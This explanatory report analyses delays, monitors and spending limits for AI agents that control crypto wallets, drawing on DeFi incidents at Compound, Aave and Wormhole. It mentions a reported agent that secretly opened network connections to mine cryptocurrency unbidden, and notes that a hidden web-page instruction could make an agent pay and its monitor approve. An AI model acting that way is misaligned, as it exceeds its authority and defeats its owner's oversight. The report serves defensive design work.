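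The model has two other weaknesses. It assumes that somebody would eventually notice every bad transaction, which was not true at Synthetify. If guardians would never recognise 40% of bad transactions, they can't catch more than 60%, however long the window. The model also assumes that people are equally alert at all hours. AIXBT's attacker struck at 2:00 a.m. UTC, and a thief who knows when the owner sleeps can time a theft so that a one-hour or even a six-hour window ends before the owner wakes.

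### Bardo's estimates for an agent

Bardo is unusual in estimating detection times for AI agents specifically. Its figures are design estimates for a planned system, not measurements:

| Problem | How the system would notice | Estimated time | Is the delay long enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to an unapproved contract | The monitoring program checks a list | Under 1 second | Yes, at any tier |
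| Trade at a very poor price | A simulation gives a different result | Under 5 seconds | Yes, at any tier |
| Gradual drift in strategy | Losses pass a set limit | 1–24 hours | Only at the highest tiers |
| Corrupted memory | A check that runs every six hours by default | 1–6 hours | Not at 10 minutes; yes at longer tiers |
| Faked reputation | Checks of the agent's record on the blockchain | 1–30 days | Not applicable |

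The first two rows give little reason for a delay. If a program can recognise an unapproved contract in under a second by checking a list, a smart contract can do the same and reject the call outright, as Bardo's PolicyCage is meant to. A delay is more useful when the evidence takes minutes or hours to arrive, for example when someone has to ask the owner whether a payment is genuine.

The estimate for drifting strategies is too generous. The alarm goes off after the vault has lost a certain amount, so the trades that caused the loss have already executed. Cancelling the queued trades limits further losses but does not recover that money. And if detection takes the full 24 hours, a 24-hour delay on the first bad trade leaves no time to cancel it.

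Lobstar Wilde lost its tokens to a fault like corrupted memory, although its memory was incomplete and nobody had tampered with it. With a check every six hours, any given 10-minute window has about a 3% chance of including one. Bardo is therefore right to call for longer delays on an agent that manages a vault.

### Two hundred transactions a day

If an agent makes 200 transactions a day and a person spends two minutes on each, the review takes 6.7 hours. If only one in ten has to wait, reviewing the delayed ones takes 40 minutes.

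Reviewer fatigue is more dangerous under a delay than under an approval rule. Under a delay, payments continue even if the reviewer stops checking, and the owner may not realise for weeks.

Safe Research's *Fiducia* (2025) says people "click 'Approve' quickly", but offers no data. The falling opposition at Compound and the second proposal at Build Finance fit the idea that attention fades when alarms repeat, but both cases involved voters, who each had little to gain from staying alert. An owner whose own money is at risk may be more careful.

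Even a clear warning does not always help. In March 2026 someone swapped tokens worth $50 million for about $35,000 worth of another token, apparently on a phone, after accepting warnings about the price. Protos' *Inside DeFi 008* puts the loss at 99.93%. Fatigue probably does not explain the mistake, since this was a single, very large trade. A delay might have given the trader time to reconsider, or a second person time to object, but only if one of them had checked the trade more carefully than the trader did the first time.

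### Programs that watch

Software could read every transaction and pass only the suspicious ones to a person. This already works to some extent for protocols. In November 2025, after an alert from the monitoring company Hypernative, the exchange Balancer paused its newer pools during an attack. Elem and Talmon report that Balancer could not pause some older pools because their contracts allowed a pause only for a fixed period after launch, which had expired.

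Fiducia, a plugin for Safe accounts from Safe Research, applies automated review to individual wallets. It immediately allows familiar transactions, such as a swap on an exchange that the owners have listed. Any other transaction executes immediately only if a cosigner signs it. The cosigner is a program that can simulate the transaction, compare it with known attacks or consult an AI model. Without its signature, the owners have to wait, for example 24 hours, and then send the transaction again.

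Fiducia's arrangement handles a breakdown better than Bardo's Warden, which still lets transactions through when its monitor is down. If Fiducia's cosigner stops working, transactions that would have executed at once have to wait. However, a cosigner's refusal only delays a transaction, so a person still has to stop it within the 24 hours. Safe Research expects about 90% of routine transactions to be unaffected in a well-configured wallet, but this is a guess about careful users.

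False alarms are the main difficulty, because most transactions are harmless. Suppose one in 1,000 transactions is bad for the agent that makes 200 a day. A monitor that catches 95% of bad transactions and wrongly flags 1% of good ones would raise about two false alarms a day and a real one about every five days. Reading these alerts would take less than five minutes a day, compared with 6.7 hours to read every transaction. But more than ten alerts would be false for every real one, and the reviewer may start to dismiss them. If the monitor cancelled flagged transactions automatically, it would cancel about two good ones a day.

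The detector that Cai and colleagues built for DAO proposals did much better in tests, where about one in five of its alerts was false. That share would be larger in a wallet where bad transactions are rarer than bad proposals were in the tests.

Fixed rules avoid some of this trouble. In January 2026 the Linea network began using a system called the Credible Layer to check transactions against rules that protocols write for themselves. One rule is that a healthy loan cannot become eligible for forced sale in a single transaction. The computer that orders Linea's transactions simulates each one and drops any that would break a rule. Elem and Talmon write that this produces no false positives by construction, but that is true only in the sense that every blocked transaction breaks a rule. A badly written rule would still block honest users. The check happens just before execution, so it needs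 no waiting period or guardian.

Attackers also try to evade monitors. Feichtinger and colleagues report that in December 2023 an attacker targeted the arbitration service Kleros by submitting a proposal through a custom contract, most likely to avoid the notification system. People discovered the proposal anyway and stopped it with a counter-proposal. But attackers reuse code, and Zhou and colleagues estimate that a comparison with earlier attack contracts could have flagged 18 of the incidents in their collection.

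An AI agent's monitor should not depend on the agent's own sources. If both read the same web page, an instruction hidden in it could cause the agent to send money and the monitor to approve the payment. A monitor that is given only the transaction and the owner's rules is harder to fool, but it has less information for judging whether an unusual payment makes sense.

### Harms that a wallet delay misses

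**Reviewing trades one at a time can miss many small losses.** If each of an agent's trades loses 0.5% of its portfolio to poor prices and fees, none looks alarming in the queue, but after 40 trades the portfolio has lost 18%. Bardo's specification would halt the agent at a 13% loss, which it would reach on the 28th trade. Limits on total losses or daily spending suit this problem better than a delay on each trade. They can also limit the damage from a theft. Withdrawal caps at the DeFi protocol Kamino did so after the hack of Step Finance, according to Protos' *Inside DeFi 004*.

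**Attacks on a protocol that the agent uses.** A guardian may be right to let a deposit through even if someone robs the protocol a month later. For example, The Defiant reports that Moonwell lost $8.7 million after someone manipulated the price of a token. Some of Moonwell's deposits had come through Mamo, a service that places its users' money in lending protocols. A delay in a user's own wallet could not have prevented the attack, because the attacker's transactions did not come from that wallet.

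Many applications request permission to collect tokens from a wallet later, as Unlock does to renew subscriptions. A timelock can delay the transaction that grants the permission, but after that the application can collect the tokens without any new transaction from the wallet. A guardian should therefore treat a request for unlimited access to a token as if it were a payment of the whole balance. To end the permission, the owner has to revoke it on the blockchain; disconnecting the wallet from the application is not enough.

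If an agent launches a fraudulent scheme that makes money for its owner, the owner may see the announcement and do nothing. Other harm involves no payment. Marino and Juels mention an agent under development at Alibaba that opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency, though nobody had told it to. Mining brings money in without any payment going out, so a timelock on the agent's wallet would have had nothing to delay.

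## What does waiting cost?

A 24-hour delay does little harm when an agent pays a $200 invoice in stablecoins, but it makes many trades pointless, mainly because prices move during the wait and other people can act in the meantime.

### How far prices move

Traders describe how much a price fluctuates by its volatility, the standard deviation of its percentage changes over a year. If each change is independent of the last, the typical move over a shorter time *t* is:

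typical move = annual volatility × √*t* (with *t* in years)

For a token with 60% annual volatility, a plausible figure for ether, one day gives 60% × √(1/365), or 3.1%. Other waits work out as follows:

| Wait | Typical move | On a $1 million trade |
|---|---|---|
| 12 seconds (one Ethereum block) | 0.04% | $370 |
| 10 minutes | 0.26% | $2,600 |
| 30 minutes | 0.45% | $4,500 |
| 24 hours | 3.1% | $31,400 |

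The price stays within the typical move about two times in three. The typical move grows with the square root of the wait, so a 24-hour wait is 144 times as long as a ten-minute one but its typical move is only 12 times as large. The formula is less reliable for waits of a few seconds. *The Free Option Problem of ePBS* (Mazorra, Öz and colleagues, 2025) notes that, in practice, volatility over short intervals grows somewhere between the square root of time and time itself.

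These figures measure uncertainty, not expected loss. If an agent buys ether every month as savings, the price is about as likely to fall during the wait as to rise, and over many purchases the gains and losses roughly cancel out. An owner who plans to hold the ether for years has already accepted far more uncertainty than one extra day adds. The wait has an expected cost when the price tends to move against the agent, as it does when the agent has promised a fixed price or is trading on information that will soon be out of date.

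### Fixed prices and free options

Suppose an agent announces that it will sell 250 ETH at $4,000 each to anyone when the delay ends. If ether has risen to $4,100 by then, a trader buys all 250 from the agent and resells them for a $25,000 profit. If ether has fallen to $3,900, nobody buys and the agent keeps tokens that have lost value.

The agent has given other traders a free call option, the right to buy at a set price without having to. *Mitigating Decentralized Finance Liquidations with Reversible Call Options* (2023) divides an option's price into intrinsic value, the profit from using it immediately, and time value, which comes from the time left. At first, the agent's offer has only time value, created by the delay, because anyone can buy ether for $4,000 elsewhere.

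That value is the average profit a trader can expect, counting cases where the price falls as zero. If price changes are normally distributed, it equals the typical move divided by √(2π), or about 0.4 times that move. On a $1 million offer, the agent can expect to lose about $1,050 with a ten-minute wait and $12,600 with a 24-hour wait. If the agent asks for 1% more than the market price, the option is worth almost nothing over ten minutes but still about $8,200 over 24 hours.

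Most swaps on a decentralised exchange avoid this problem because they execute at the pool's current price, but they fail if that price is below the agent's minimum. If the minimum is 1% below the price at the announcement, a ten-minute delay would almost never cause a sale to fail, but a 24-hour delay would do so more than a third of the time. To reduce the failure rate for a 24-hour delay to 5%, the agent would have to set its minimum 5.2% below the price at the announcement, which leaves more room for front-running.

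A right to cancel also reduces the loss if the owner watches the price and withdraws the offer before anyone can take it. It creates the opposite problem for a dealer who has promised the agent a price, because the owner now decides last and can complete the trade if it is profitable or cancel it otherwise. A sensible dealer would quote a worse price to make up for this.

Even a few seconds can be valuable to a trader who can still cancel. Mazorra and colleagues studied a design for Ethereum's Glamsterdam upgrade in which the company that builds a block commits to it, but can cancel it within about eight seconds by withholding some of its data. A builder could include a large trade, watch the price on another exchange, and cancel if the trade turned out badly. Using almost 1.9 million past blocks, they estimated that cancelling would be profitable in 0.82% of blocks on average, but in up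 to 6% on very volatile days. The people who supply tokens to exchange pools would bear the loss. The study did not involve AI agents, but an agent's fixed-price offer would have the same weakness and would also lose the most money on volatile days.

### Short-lived opportunities

Arbitrage means profiting from a difference between prices that ought to match. Cheng, Yang and Zou (2026), in *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*, measured how long such differences last on Polymarket, a prediction market where a share pays $1 if an event happens. Suppose one share pays if team A wins a basketball game, and another pays if team B wins, or loses by one point. At least one of them must pay, so a trader who can buy both for a total of 99 cents is sure to make at least a cent.

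In 173 games they found 290 chances to combine two markets in this way. Nearly all came during play, when they lasted a median of 16 seconds. Mispricing within a single market was rarer, with only seven cases, which lasted a median of 3.6 seconds. Their software took 3.6 to 5.5 seconds to check all the markets, so it must have missed some shorter cases. A one-minute delay would have ruled out most of these trades, but they would have earned little. About 77% of the two-market chances had room for an average of only 14.8 shares, which would earn 15 cents at the median return of about 1%.

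*Win Fast or Lose Slow* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much speed matters to AI agents in a trading simulation. A 14-billion-parameter model earned 17.20% in a day when it took 1.3 seconds to respond and 23.14% when it was compressed to respond in 0.8 seconds. Speed did not make up for poor decisions, as a model half the size responded in 0.4 seconds and lost 12.94%. The simulation used one day of prices for two stocks and gave faster agents better prices by design. It therefore shows that delay is expensive when agents compete on speed, but not how often real agents do so.

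Many AI agents are too slow for such races anyway. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a review of 15 academic trading systems built on language models, found that the most widely used one, TradingAgents, takes over four minutes to decide, so it would miss a 16-second opportunity with or without a delay. But a ten-minute delay would more than triple its reaction time, which could matter if it trades on news.

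*Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey, describes a compromise in which a fast process handles routine decisions and passes difficult ones to a slower process that reasons in several steps. A delay would harm the difficult decisions less, because the agent has already given up the chance to be first.

The effect of a delay is harder to predict for slower strategies. In *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings*, Xue (2026) ran 12 trading strategies, five of them based on language models, on the same artificial prices. In one setting, every order executed immediately and in full. In another, orders executed one time step later, with higher costs, and some were only partly filled. In volatile markets, these differences changed how the strategies ranked by risk-adjusted return. The agreement between the two rankings was 0.21 in volatile markets and 0.82 in calm ones, on a scale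 where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Both estimates are very uncertain.

All five language-model strategies ranked higher in the slower setting, and some earned more. DeepSeek's average return rose from 5.0% to 7.6%. Xue argues that frequent trading was already costly and that the slower setting prevented some of it. A delay could therefore help an agent that trades too much, though a limit on the number of trades would do this more directly. The slower setting changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from the delay.

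### A loan that needs more collateral

DeFi borrowers usually have to deposit collateral worth more than the loan. If the collateral's value falls too far, anyone may repay part of the debt and take some of the collateral at a discount. This is called liquidation.

Suppose an agent deposits 10 ETH worth $40,000 and borrows 30,000 USDC. The protocol allows liquidation once the debt exceeds 80% of the collateral's value, which happens when ether falls from $4,000 to below $3,750. A liquidator might then repay $15,000 of the debt and take $15,750 worth of ether, including a 5% bonus. The owner loses the $750 bonus and has in effect sold that ether after its price fell.

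The agent notices the danger when ether reaches $3,800 and tries to add 2 ETH, which would lower the liquidation price to $3,125. A drop of only 1.3% would now trigger liquidation, and the extra collateral has to wait. At 60% annual volatility, the chance that ether touches $3,750 first is:

| Delay on the extra collateral | Chance of liquidation during the wait |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | Almost none |
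| 1 hour | 4% |
| 6 hours | 40% |
| 24 hours | 67% |

The real chance is probably higher, because agents tend to need extra collateral when the market is falling and unusually volatile. Repaying some of the debt would also help, but the delay would apply to that payment too.

The agent could act earlier instead, but to keep the risk below 1% under a 24-hour delay, it would have to announce the extra collateral while ether was still above about $4,070. Ether was already below that price when the agent took out the loan, so in practice the agent would have to borrow less from the start. The delay would then leave more of the owner's money idle, even if the price never fell.

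### Small payments and bundled transactions

When agents make small stablecoin payments for data or computing, a mandatory delay slows their work but adds hardly any price risk. If an agent has to buy 20 pieces of information, each depending on the last, a ten-minute delay on each payment adds three hours and 20 minutes to the job. Announcing and then executing a payment also takes two blockchain transactions instead of one, and the extra fee could be more than the payment, which averaged 41 cents in Keyrock's count.

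A separate wallet with a small balance, like the one in the ERC-8199 draft, avoids most of the waiting. The agent would wait once to move $20 into the wallet, and could then make its payments without delay.

Some transactions combine several steps, and if any step fails, the blockchain cancels all of them. For example, an agent might move its $30,000 loan to a cheaper lender. It takes out a flash loan, repays the old lender, withdraws its 10 ETH of collateral, deposits it with the new lender, borrows $30,000 there, and repays the flash loan.

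A delay on each step would make refinancing with a flash loan impossible, because the borrower has to repay the flash loan within the same transaction. A timelock can instead hold all the steps and execute them in one transaction when the delay ends, but the instructions must allow for changes during the wait. At 5% annual interest, a $30,000 debt grows by about $4 a day. If the instructions repay exactly $30,000, a few dollars of debt remain, the old lender does not release all the collateral, and the transaction fails. The agent should instead instruct the contract to repay the full balance owed at execution.

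For arbitrage, delaying the whole bundle as a unit does not help, because the price difference will be gone by the time it executes. There is still some reason to make large bundles wait, since Algithami notes that combining steps in one irreversible transaction can magnify the damage from a failure.

### Compound's faulty rewards

The clearest example of a delay adding to harm comes from Compound, a lending protocol run by people, which rewards its users with a token called COMP. On 29 September 2021, a change to the reward system, Proposal 62, took effect after a unanimous vote. A bug in it let some users claim far more COMP than they were due. No deposits were at risk, but Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards* reports that any fix would take at least seven days under Compound's voting and timelock rules.

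Proposal 63, a stopgap that came within hours, would have switched off COMP rewards until someone wrote a proper fix, according to Compound Digest's *Compound Treasury Updates, COMP Bug Fix, Dynamic Risk Parameters* (2021). Its author cancelled it on 6 October, after the vote, because it would have broken other services that claim COMP. Meanwhile, voters were considering Proposal 64, which repaired the bug without that side effect. ForkLog (2021) reported that on 7 October Compound Labs, the company that first developed the protocol, announced that Proposal 64 had passed and could be executed in two days. Compound Digest dates the execution to 8 October, while Blockworks dates it to Saturday, 9 October.

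The amount at risk grew during the wait. On Sunday 3 October, somebody called a function named `drip()`, which sent about two months' worth of COMP into the faulty contract. According to Slashdot, this added 202,472.5 COMP and brought the total at risk to 490,000 COMP, about $162 million. About 41% of that total, or $67 million, entered the contract after Compound's developers knew about the bug and had proposed a way to stop it.

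Of this amount, users returned 163,000 COMP, and another 130,000 stayed unclaimed in the contract. About 200,000 COMP, worth roughly $60 million at the time, was still missing in mid-October.

The timelock accounted for only about the last two days, and voting took up most of the rest. Proposal 62 had also gone through a vote and a timelock, so the process failed to catch the bug and then slowed the repair. Robert Leshner, Compound's founder, saw this as a reason to improve how the community makes changes and rejected the idea that DeFi could not be run safely. Someone with only the power to pause rewards immediately could probably have prevented much of the loss.

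An AI agent could face a similar problem on a smaller scale. If attackers start draining a protocol where the agent has deposited money, a wallet that delays every transaction also delays the agent's withdrawal.

### When slowness costs the market little

A trader who loses an arbitrage race misses the profit, but the winner corrects the price anyway. The market gains very little from the correction arriving a thousandth of a second sooner. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, argue that the race happens because exchanges handle orders one at a time as they arrive. They propose collecting orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and executing them together at a single price. Traders would then compete mostly on price, since arriving slightly earlier within the same interval would gain them nothing.

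The races also raise costs for everyone else. Dealers who post prices lose money when a faster trader takes an outdated price before they can change it, so they charge more to cover the losses. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) estimates that this costs about 0.5 basis points, or $50 on a $1 million trade, and that ending the races would reduce the cost of trading by 17%.

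Several exchanges have tried short delays known as speed bumps. In 2019 the German derivatives exchange Eurex began to delay some orders for French share options by three milliseconds. The delay applied only to orders that accept someone else's posted price, which gave dealers time to update their prices. *Securing Passive Liquidity* (Le Moign, 2024) found that the gap between the best buying and selling prices narrowed by 15.9%, while trading volume fell by 5.1%. The gap narrowed by 7.2% on Euronext, a rival exchange with no delay.

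Researchers disagree about the effects of a similar delay in Canada, where the exchange TSX Alpha introduced a random wait of one to three milliseconds in 2015 but exempted some large posted orders. *The Value of a Millisecond* (Chen, Foley and colleagues, 2017) concluded that fast dealers on Alpha gained at the expense of other dealers and overall market quality. *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges* (Anderson, Andrews and colleagues, 2018) found no material change in trading costs across the Canadian market. The second result is somewhat more convincing because it used regulatory data that identified individual trading desks. But Alpha changed its fees at the same time, so the delay's effect is hard to isolate.

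A mandatory delay, or speed bump, does not necessarily stop traders from competing on speed. *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* (2019) used a laboratory market to test whether such delays reduce what traders spend on being fast. Le Moign reports that delaying only orders that accept a posted price reduced this spending by 20%, while delaying all orders made no difference.

Blockchain auctions can directly measure what traders will pay to avoid a delay. Since April 2025 Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum, has delayed ordinary transactions by 200 milliseconds and auctioned the right to skip this delay for one minute at a time. *The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization* (Messias and Ferreira Torres, 2025) found that bidders paid 2,442.84 ETH, about $7.1 million, in the first year, or about $14 a minute. Three companies won 99.74% of the auctions, and traders used the fast lane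 mainly for arbitrage between Arbitrum and centralised exchanges. About 95% of transactions went through the ordinary lane, which suggests that the delay matters to very few users, although most of them had no easy way to buy faster access.

All these delays are far shorter than a timelock's. A 24-hour wait is almost 29 million times as long as Eurex's delay, so the studies cannot show that it would be harmless. They suggest that the cost to society depends on who else can act without waiting. If one agent has to wait a day, other traders will correct the price, and only the agent's owner loses. If most of the traders who correct prices had to wait, prices could differ between exchanges for hours. Delaying liquidators would be worse, since lenders rely on them to act before the collateral is worth less than the debt.

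The Eurex delay also let dealers withdraw outdated prices immediately. But if a timelock applied to every action, an agent that posts prices on an exchange would have to wait to withdraw an offer, while everyone else could accept it immediately.

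## Which transactions should wait, and for how long?

A delay is worthwhile if, on average, it prevents more in losses than it adds in costs. By this measure, a change to an agent's permissions should usually wait, but a fixed-price trade in a volatile token usually should not. Two large crypto services, Wormhole and Aave, already apply different waits and limits to different actions. People and conventional software run both services, so they provide only indirect evidence about AI agents.

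### A swap and a change of permissions

Suppose an agent announces that it will sell $1 million of ether at a fixed price. There is a 0.1% chance that the swap is malicious, in which case the owner loses all the money, so the expected loss without a delay is $1,000. If guardians notice half of all bad transactions within an hour, a ten-minute wait catches about 11% of them and saves $109 on average. But the wait also gives other traders a free option on the price, which costs the owner about $1,050. Longer waits save more and cost much more:

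| Wait | Expected saving | Cost of the free option | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | $109 | $1,050 | −$940 |
| 1 hour | $500 | $2,560 | −$2,060 |
| 6 hours | $980 | $6,280 | −$5,300 |
| 24 hours | $1,000 | $12,600 | −$11,600 |

These inputs are illustrative, and changing some of them reverses the result. The ten-minute wait would break even if about 1% of such swaps were malicious. A wait of just under two hours has the lowest break-even rate, about 0.5%, so no wait breaks even if the share of malicious swaps is smaller than that.

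An owner could delay only the swaps that look suspicious. If a monitor flags 95% of malicious swaps and 1% of harmless ones, about 9% of the swaps it flags are malicious. Delaying a flagged swap by an hour then saves about $43,000 on average and still costs $2,560. The malicious swaps that the monitor misses go through at once.

Faster detection does not justify the wait unless it also lets the owner shorten it. Even if guardians caught every malicious swap within ten minutes, they would save $1,000, slightly less than the wait costs. A one-minute wait costs about $330.

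The price terms matter most. If the swap executes at that day's market price, the free option mostly disappears, although a public notice may still lead to front-running. A fixed-price swap between two dollar stablecoins is also cheap to delay because their prices hardly move. With 1% annual volatility instead of the 60% assumed for ether, the option costs one sixtieth as much.

Now suppose the agent asks permission to invest the same $1 million in another lending protocol, with the same chance of malice and the same possible loss. The request fixes no price, so nobody gets an option. If the new protocol pays one percentage point more interest a year, waiting a day costs the owner $27.

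| Action | Saving and cost, 10 minutes | Saving and cost, 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Sell ether at a fixed price | $109 and $1,050 | $1,000 and $12,600 |
| Swap stablecoins at a fixed price | $109 and $18 | $1,000 and $210 |
| Permit a new protocol | $109 and under $1 | $1,000 and $27 |

With a median detection time of one hour, few problems remain undetected after a day. But nearly a tenth of the victims that Zhou and colleagues studied paused their protocol only on the second day. If an agent's guardians were equally slow, a second day of delay would save about another $90 and cost another $27. This supports waits of several days for changes to permissions, like the ones IPOR recommends for its vaults.

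An owner who keeps most of their savings in the wallet may also accept a wait that costs more than it saves on average, for the same reason people buy insurance. But a 24-hour wait on the ether swap would be very expensive insurance, because it costs more than 12 times the expected loss.

### When a thief splits a transfer

Many designs delay only transactions above a certain size. In the example, the savings and costs of a delay both grow in proportion to the amount, so if a delay is worthwhile for a $1 million swap, it is also worthwhile for a $100 one. The better reason for a size threshold is that a guardian needs about as long to review a small transaction as a large one, and two minutes of a person's time is worth more than an expected saving of at most ten cents.

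A threshold that applies to each transaction separately is easy to avoid. If payments under $10,000 go through immediately, a thief can send $450,000 as 46 payments within a few minutes. A cumulative limit prevents this by adding up all payments from the account over a period and delaying any that would take the total over the limit.

Wormhole, a service that moves tokens between blockchains, uses both kinds of limit. A transfer needs signatures from 13 of its 19 "Guardians", who check that the sender really deposited the tokens on the first blockchain. The Guardians can add an optional check called the Governor, which is meant to limit the damage if a thief exploits a bug. According to its design document, *Governor*, each blockchain has a daily limit and a lower threshold for a single large transfer, both in dollars:

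| Transfer | What happens |
|---|---|
| At or above the large-transfer threshold | Waits 24 hours and does not count towards the daily limit |
| Smaller, and within the daily limit | Goes through without an added wait |
| Smaller, but over the daily limit | Waits until there is room, or for 24 hours at most |

The thresholds vary between blockchains. The Sei network at one point had a daily limit of $1 million and a large-transfer threshold of $100,000. A thief who tried to move $5 million out of Sei in one transfer would have had to wait a day. Splitting the money into 51 transfers of about $98,000 would have gained little, because only ten would have fitted within the daily limit.

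During the wait, each Guardian can delete a suspicious transfer from its own queue. A transfer needs signatures from 13 of the 19 Guardians, so seven deletions block it. Thirteen Guardians can also agree to release a transfer early. If nobody objects, the Governor releases the whole $5 million after 24 hours regardless of the daily limit, so the delay gives the Guardians time to react but does not cap the loss. The delay holds only if at least seven Guardians use the Governor, because otherwise there are enough Guardians outside it to sign the transfer immediately.

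The Governor values each token at a fixed minimum price or the latest market price, whichever is higher. This stops a thief from making a large transfer look small by pushing down the token's price.

The cumulative limit delays honest users' transfers. Wormhole raised Sei's limits twice in one week, and transfers still filled them. *Proposal to increase Governor limits for Sei Blockchain* quotes one Guardian's records, which showed 1,717 held transfers worth about $7.1 million. They averaged about $4,100, far below the large-transfer threshold, and waited only because other people had used up the day's allowance. A malicious user could cause the same congestion, and preventing this is not one of the Governor's goals, according to the design document.

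Wormhole (2024) announced a partial remedy in June 2024. For some stablecoins, money that arrives on a blockchain now offsets money that leaves, so traders who move the same sum back and forth no longer use up the limit. Wormhole tested the idea on past transfers and found it would reduce delays. But honest deposits also make room for a thief's withdrawals.

Circle, the issuer of USDC, also limits how much money can skip a wait. According to its *required block confirmations* page, fast transfers between blockchains share a global allowance, while standard transfers wait for finality. The allowance is meant to limit losses if a blockchain drops a recent block, not to catch theft.

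A cumulative limit is simpler for a single agent's wallet, since no strangers share it, but the details still matter:

- The limit should cover the last 24 hours at any moment. If it resets at midnight, a thief can take a full day's allowance at 23:59 and another at 00:01.
- It should apply to the whole account. If each key or token has its own limit, a thief who controls several can use all of them.
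- A daily limit of $5,000 still allows a loss of $150,000 over 30 days if nobody notices, so a lower monthly limit is useful too.

Some developers have already built cumulative limits for AI agents. One hackathon project listed on Chainlink's website lets an agent borrow against its owner's deposits to pay bills, up to $100 per transaction and $200 a day. It has made six real payments. Chainlink also lists a test-network project in which no agent may move more than 10% of the funds or act more than five times an hour. If the 10% limit applies to each action separately, five actions could move 41% of the money in an hour.

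### How Aave limits automated changes

Aave, the largest lending protocol in DeFi, has many settings that must be adjusted often, such as the total amount of each token that people may borrow. Voting on every change would be slow, so Aave's token holders approved "risk stewards", smart contracts that let an appointed party change certain settings within fixed limits.

The company Chaos Labs managed Aave's risks until April 2026 and automated many of these changes. Chaos Labs and BGD Labs' *[ARFC] Chaos Risk Agents*, which passed a preliminary vote in November 2025, sets out the process:

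1. Chaos Labs' software calculates a new value and publishes it in a contract called the Risk Oracle.
2. The Agent Hub, a contract that serves all the automated settings on one network, checks general conditions, such as whether enough time has passed since the last change.
3. A smaller contract, the Risk Agent for that setting, checks that the new value is within the permitted range and applies it to Aave.

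Aave's token holders own the Agent Hub and can withdraw any Risk Agent's permissions. Despite the name, a Risk Agent is a fixed program with no language model. Like an AI agent, it can change a system holding billions of dollars without a person approving each step.

*AGRS (Risk Stewards) migration to Risk Agents* lists the limits, which include:

| Setting | Largest change | Minimum time between changes |
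|---|---|---|
| Total deposits or borrowing allowed in a token | 30% of the current value | 3 days |
| Discount applied to certain bond-like tokens | 1 percentage point | 2 days |
| Extra interest when nearly all of a token is on loan | 4 percentage points | 8 hours |

Each Risk Agent is also limited to changing settings for the tokens or markets on its list. The minimum times limit how often a setting can change, but a permitted change takes effect immediately, with no delay window in which someone could cancel it.

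Small steps can also add up. Ten increases of 30% would multiply a borrowing limit by almost 14 in about a month. The limits also don't ensure that a change goes in the right direction. LlamaRisk, Aave's other risk adviser, reported that in February 2026 the automated system reduced the extra interest on ether loans during a shortage, when it should have raised it. The rate stayed below the system's published minimum for more than 125 hours.

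### The wstETH liquidations of March 2026

On 10 March 2026 a Risk Agent's first update made Aave undervalue a token called wstETH by 2.85%, and liquidators seized collateral from 34 accounts that had been safe a moment earlier. The token represents ether that its holder has staked, meaning locked up to help run Ethereum in return for rewards. One wstETH is worth a slowly growing number of stETH, a related token. To prevent anyone from inflating this exchange rate and borrowing too much, Aave limits how fast it can grow:

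highest accepted rate = rate at the last snapshot + growth allowance × time since the snapshot

Nobody had updated the snapshot for more than a year. Chaos Labs' *Post-Mortem* (2026) explains what went wrong:

1. The software tried to raise the snapshot from 1.1572 to 1.2282, the real exchange rate seven days earlier.
2. A safety limit allowed an increase of at most 3% every three days, so the new snapshot was only 1.1919.
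3. No such limit applied to the snapshot's date, which the software set to seven days earlier as planned.
4. The formula added a week's growth to a number that was far too low. It gave a highest accepted rate of about 1.1939, while the real rate was close to 1.23.

The affected borrowers had used wstETH as collateral for large ether loans. This is normally fairly safe because the two prices move together, so Aave lets such borrowers keep a very thin margin. An error of 2.85% was enough to make their loans eligible for liquidation.

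LlamaRisk's *wstETH Chaos Labs Risk Oracle Failure* (2026) puts the update at 11:46 UTC, about two hours after Aave had authorised the Risk Agent. Forty-seven liquidations followed within two minutes. Chaos Labs had paused the automated updates by 13:13, and the correct price returned at 15:53.

Liquidators took 10,938 wstETH from the borrowers and repaid about $26.6 million of their debt. Because the repayment offset most of the lost collateral, the borrowers' net loss was about $1.03 million, according to LlamaRisk's *Ensuring Continuity of Aave's Risk Management* (2026). Chaos Labs estimated that liquidators gained 499 ETH, which is almost the same amount. Aave recovered about 141 ETH from companies involved in building the block and promised to compensate the borrowers in full.

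The two companies disagree about who was at fault. Chaos Labs described an unusual case of mismatch between its software and the contract's limits. LlamaRisk replied on Aave's forum that the contract's 3% limit was fixed and public, so the software should have allowed for it. LlamaRisk has the better argument, though it was also asking for more authority over such updates and later took over Chaos Labs' work.

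Waiting another day would have made almost no difference in this case, because the exchange rate of wstETH normally moves by less than 0.1% a week and the snapshot was already more than a year out of date. But the Agent Hub applied the update one block, or about 12 seconds, after it was published, according to Rekt's *Aave*, which was written anonymously.

It is less certain that anyone would have used the wait to cancel the update. LlamaRisk argues that a simulation would have revealed the error, as would comparing the new limit with the current rate. But nobody outside Chaos Labs could have stopped the update, so outsiders had little reason to run either check. Rekt mentions a report that the software had submitted a similar faulty update a month earlier, which did no harm because the Risk Agent was not yet connected. If the report is accurate, that update was public for weeks without anyone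 acting on it. A one-day wait would therefore probably have prevented the losses only if a named guardian had been responsible for simulating each update.

The contract could perhaps have rejected the update without a wait if it had a rule against limits below the current exchange rate. But Chaos Labs pointed out that Aave's limit sometimes has to be below the reported rate to block a manipulated price. Chaos Labs therefore warned against automatically pausing liquidations after an unusual fall, and promised to add a check to its own software instead. A person has an advantage over a fixed rule here because they can find out whether the reported rate is genuine.

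Aave had a design for such a review. *[ARFC] Manual Risk Agents (manual AGRS migration)* proposed a one-day timelock on changes people submit by hand, to give "extra pre-execution visibility". LlamaRisk and an emergency group called the Aave Protocol Guardian could each have cancelled a change during that day. The proposal would also have shortened the minimum time between most changes from three days to two, keeping the total at three days with the timelock. It left automated changes for later, and would not have covered the March update even if it had been in force.

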